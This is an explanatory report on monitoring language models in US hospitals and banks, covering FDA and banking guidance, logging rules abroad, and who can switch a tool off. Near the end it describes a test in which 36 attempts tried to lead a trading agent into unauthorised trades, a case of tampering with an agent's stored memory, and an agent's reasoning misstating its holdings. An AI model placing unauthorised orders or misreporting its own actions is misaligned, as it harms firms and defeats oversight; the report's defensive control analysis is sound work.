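As of late 2026, neither the US medical device regulator nor the federal banking regulators have written monitoring rules specifically for language models. General rules apply to some uses, and the financial rules in Britain, Canada and the EU are broader. But hospitals and banks largely decide for themselves what to record and who may switch a system off when a monitor raises an alarm.

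### What the FDA has put forward

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images and includes language models. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three possible checks on a device after it goes on sale: rerunning benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of its outputs, and watching for drift or declining performance.

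These checks would catch different problems. Rerunning a fixed benchmark can reveal that a vendor has changed the model, but not that the patients have changed, because the test questions stay the same. Drift monitoring can detect either change but can't show whether it is harmful. Clinicians who read a random sample of outputs can find harmful errors from either cause, but few hospitals can spare them for long.

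None of this is binding. The FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Comments were due by 19 October, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500. Formal policy could take years. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from Covington, another law firm, notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the key guidance came years later.

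The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This is worth considering because nobody can test every input to an open-ended system in advance. However, Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has allowed a similar trade in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. She also identifies a gap in the existing quality rules. A change to a device's design triggers new checks after release, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change.

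In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, and it had not finalized the guidance by October 2026. The agency put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of advice on generative AI.

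### Which hospital tools count as devices?

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Billing and scheduling tools usually fall outside that definition. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act also excludes some tools that support clinical decisions, if the clinician independently reviews their recommendations.

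The FDA relaxed its approach further in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce device rules against certain tools that give a single recommendation, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions for exclusion.

It is unclear whether a program that drafts discharge summaries counts as a medical device. A draft that only condenses the notes looks like paperwork, but one that names the antibiotic as the cause of a reaction comes close to a diagnosis. The August paper doesn't settle which generative tools are devices. It does recognise that a chatbot may start with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on, so the same product could behave like an excluded tool at first and like a device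 later.

The exclusion for decision support relies on clinicians to catch errors, but a clinician who is able to review a recommendation may still not review it properly. The evidence that clinicians catch these errors is mixed at best. In the dermatology experiment with CORA, physicians gave up their own answer in about a third of the cases where they were right and the assistant was wrong.

Manufacturers of tools that are medical devices must report adverse events to the FDA. The reporting form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but nothing specific to AI. The American Hospital Association suggests adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it is now used on. This would help, but someone must still notice a problem to report it, and potentially harmful advice often causes no visible injury, as in the Nairobi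 study.

### What still binds American banks

For 15 years, American banks managed their models under SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. It asked banks to validate each model by assessing its *conceptual soundness* (whether its design and assumptions make sense), monitoring it in use, and carrying out *outcomes analysis* (comparing its outputs with what happened). Staff independent of the developers were supposed to do the validation.

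On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three parts for traditional models and for AI that is neither generative nor agentic (able to act on its own over several steps). A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a formula that scores a borrower from ten numbers, but not a language model that reads the same borrower's accounts.

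Excluding language models from SR 26-2 matters less than it seems, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, and they expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. That power doesn't come from the guidance, so it presumably still applies to language models. In the footnote, the regulators also tell banks to choose controls for excluded tools through their own risk management.

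*Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin accompanying the change, said the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

A bank can choose to apply the three parts of validation to a language model, but outcomes analysis suits some uses much better than others. The bank can compare the model's score for a news headline with the next day's return, but a summary has no later outcome to check it against.

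### Rules in other countries

British and Canadian supervisors include AI in their rules on model risk, and the EU has detailed rules for trading algorithms. Ren and colleagues summarise these alongside an American rule on brokers' records:

| Rule | What it applies to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UK: SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority | All models that inform business decisions, including AI | A rating of each model by importance and complexity, which sets priorities for validation |
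| Canada: Guideline E-23, from May 2027 | Models, explicitly including AI | A risk rating that sets how often and how deeply the firm reviews the model |
| EU: RTS 6, since 2018 | Trading algorithms | Tests before use, limits on orders, real-time monitoring, records and a means of stopping the algorithm |
| EU: AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Automatic logs throughout the system's life, kept for at least six months |
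| US: SEC Rule 17a-4 | Electronic records of broker-dealers | Storage that nobody can overwrite, or a trail from which the firm can recreate altered records |

At a bank with offices in London and New York, the same language model could therefore fall under model-risk rules in one city but not the other. The EU's logging rule may not apply directly to a trading agent, because trading isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. According to Ren and colleagues, none of the supervisors' texts they examined prescribes a record format for agents or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its own decisions.

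### Monitoring abilities instead of tasks

Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals monitor a model's ability, such as summarising, across all the tasks that use it. They imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from clinic visits and write discharge instructions for patients. Missing information is reported only occasionally in each task, so nobody sees a pattern. When the hospital groups the reports from all three tasks, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It adds a step that shortens long inputs, which fixes the problem in all three.

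Grouping reports across tasks makes a shared fault easier to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three tasks produces 200 documents a month and staff normally report omissions in 1% of them, or two per task. The fault raises this to five per task. If reports arrive independently, a task would get five or more by chance in about 5% of months, so no single task looks very unusual. Together, the tasks have 15 reports instead of the usual six, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about 0.1% of months.

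Grouping can also hide a fault. If only the discharge instructions get worse, the total is 5 + 2 + 2 = 9, and chance would produce nine or more in about 15% of months. The count for discharge instructions alone would look more suspicious than the total. A hospital should probably track both the total and the separate counts, and accept a few more false alarms.

The total shows only that something is wrong. The hospital can identify length as the cause only if it has recorded the length of every input, including those that drew no complaints. It also needs a steady supply of reports, but users of the assistant in Brussels rated fewer than 1% of its responses in routine use. Automatic judges could make up for some of the missing ratings.

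Kellogg and colleagues haven't tested their proposal in a hospital. They admit that their list of abilities is incomplete and that hospitals will have to set their own alarm thresholds. They also warn that central monitoring will miss some uses, because staff write prompts for private use and never report them. They suggest rewarding people who turn such prompts into official tools.

### Ten records of a trading decision

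For trading agents, Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. They list ten kinds of record that would help, ordered here from most to least common in the studies they surveyed. The second column applies the list to an invented agent that buys shares in the lender during the week when short-term borrowing freezes.

| Record | What it could show about the purchase |
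|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent's stated reason, such as "adequate liquidity", and how sure it claimed to be |
| Time-stamped inputs | Whether news of the freeze had reached the agent before it ordered |
| Model version and settings | Whether the vendor had changed the model since the firm tested it |
| Messages between agents | Whether another agent had passed on the view that the lender was sound |
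| Evaluation over time | How often earlier calls with the same confidence proved right |
| State and memory | When the agent stored that view, and which later orders used it |
| Order linked to intent | What the order was for, and whether it passed the firm's limits |
| Human intervention | Who approved or overrode the order |
| External records | How many shares the broker actually bought |
| Replay on identical inputs | Whether the agent makes the same purchase again |

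Ren and colleagues' test requires five of these records: the inputs, the reasoning, the model's version and settings, the link from order to intent, and any human intervention. No study in the survey records all five, and none records more than three. This is limited evidence about real firms, because most of the studies built or tested research systems, and a bank may keep better records of its own orders. Ren and colleagues call their coding of the studies provisional, and they could read only parts of some studies.

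The agent's own reasoning is the most common record and the least reliable. Outside records can reveal its errors. In the survey's invented Nvidia example, the agent's reasoning puts the firm's holding at 3,000 shares, but the broker filled only 800 of the last 1,000 shares ordered, so the firm owns 2,800. Records of the agent's memory matter too. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, tampering with an agent's stored state led to a 61% loss that the risk controls failed to prevent.

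Good records don't guarantee that anyone will find the cause of a failure. In a test outside finance, on failed runs by teams of AI agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the step that caused the failure in only 14.2%.

A hospital could keep a similar record for each discharge summary, listing which notes the model received, which version and prompt produced the draft, what the clinician changed, and who signed it. For the woman who reacted to the heart drug, this record would show whether the model received the letter from her outside cardiologist. If it didn't, the hospital has to fix the way it gathers documents, but a better search tool won't help if the model received the letter and failed to use it.

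### Cost, privacy and divided responsibility

The most obvious objection to monitoring is its cost. The American Hospital Association warns that rural hospitals and others with few resources may not have the staff to monitor AI at all, and that many have avoided using it for this reason. Most of the money goes to paying people who can read and judge the outputs, and storage is a minor expense. A record of 200,000 words takes roughly 1.2 megabytes as plain text, so 1,000 of them a day would fill about 440 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk.

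Kellogg and colleagues reply that hospitals could share the work. Many use the same underlying models, so a hospital that finds a fault could warn the rest. The warning might also be useful to hospitals with other vendors, because models from different developers learn from similar text. Sharing results would help a small hospital catch faults in the model, but not faults in its own templates or record system.

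Logs also create a privacy risk because they can contain a second copy of a hospital's most sensitive notes. Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals can share monitoring without exchanging patient data or models, as long as they log their use of AI in a standard way, and they point to a protocol called MedLog. Within a hospital, the log could store each note's identifier and version instead of its text, if the record system keeps old versions.

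Deleting logs early protects privacy but destroys evidence. If errors come to light evenly over the year after they occur, a hospital that keeps logs for only six months will discover half of them after deleting the relevant logs.

When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in real use, more than 100 people and organisations replied, and they disagreed about who should be responsible. MedTech Dive reports that device companies opposed new universal requirements, while hospitals and surgeons wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring. Patients asked for open reporting, and one wanted to know when a model had been updated.

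Concept drift and covariate shift can both make a model less accurate even if it is "locked", meaning it doesn't change by itself. This weakens the Medical Device Manufacturers Association's suggestion that locked models may not need monitoring after sale.

The American Hospital Association wants vendors to be accountable for the tools they sell, but it also asks the FDA to exempt decision support and administrative tools from monitoring standards. If the FDA agreed to both requests, those standards would not require anyone to monitor many of the language models that hospitals use.

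According to MedTech Dive, the August paper gives manufacturers the main responsibility, with a possible role for clinicians and hospitals. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product, even if another company built the underlying model and can change it. The FDA therefore asks how manufacturers could detect such changes, for example through contracts or technical controls. The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information, which manufacturers could cite in their applications.

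The answer is clearer in finance. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, holds a trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others. Similarly, for the vendor models that SR 26-2 covers, sound practice includes monitoring the model and comparing its outputs with outcomes, even though the bank may never see the code or training data.

It seems sensible to divide monitoring according to what each party can see. Only the model's developer knows that an update is coming. The manufacturer can compare errors across all its customers. Only the hospital can see that its patients or templates have changed, or that its doctors have stopped editing the drafts. A contract could require notice of every update, a fixed version for a minimum period, and access to the logs. A large hospital chain could probably negotiate these terms more easily than a rural clinic.

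### Who can switch it off, and what happens then?

An alarm helps only if the person who sees it can act on it. At Michigan, a hospital committee decided to switch off the sepsis alarm. SR 26-2 describes a similar requirement for people who review conventional models. They need the expertise to challenge a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed.

Many errors can get through while a hospital waits for a committee to suspend a tool. In the earlier example of a failing flag, reviewers missed 30 wrong notes a day instead of four, so a two-week wait for the next meeting would let through about 26 × 14 = 364 additional errors. A hospital could allow one named person on each shift to suspend a tool immediately and let the committee decide whether to restart it.

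A clinic that suspends a tool also loses its benefits. The tool in Nairobi, for example, reduced a risk in 118 visits. A hospital can sometimes suspend only part of a tool. In the example from Kellogg and colleagues, it could stop using the model for long records and keep using it for short ones until the problem is fixed. They also advise deciding in advance who will look for the cause, since many faults need only a better prompt, an updated document database or more user training.

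Staff have to take over the work in the meantime, and they may be out of practice. Kellogg and colleagues worry that this loss of skill will make it difficult to take a failing model offline, so they recommend that professionals regularly do high-impact tasks without AI. Staff also need time to do the extra work. If a hospital discharges 100 patients a day and writing a summary takes 15 minutes longer than checking a draft, its doctors need another 25 hours a day. A hospital that has already cut staff because of the model may not have that time.

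In trading, a firm can stop an agent without its cooperation if a separate program has to authorise every order. Ren and colleagues describe a test of this design that made 36 attempts to get an agent to place unauthorised trades. An agent with direct access to trading accepted all 36, and one with the rules written into its prompt accepted 20. The design with separate authorisation accepted none and still allowed all eight legitimate orders. The test is small and shows only that the mechanism works, but it is a good reason not to rely on a prompt to stop an agent.

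Stopping new orders leaves the firm with whatever the agent has already bought. A trader then has to check the broker's record of how many of the lender's shares the firm holds and decide whether to keep or sell them.
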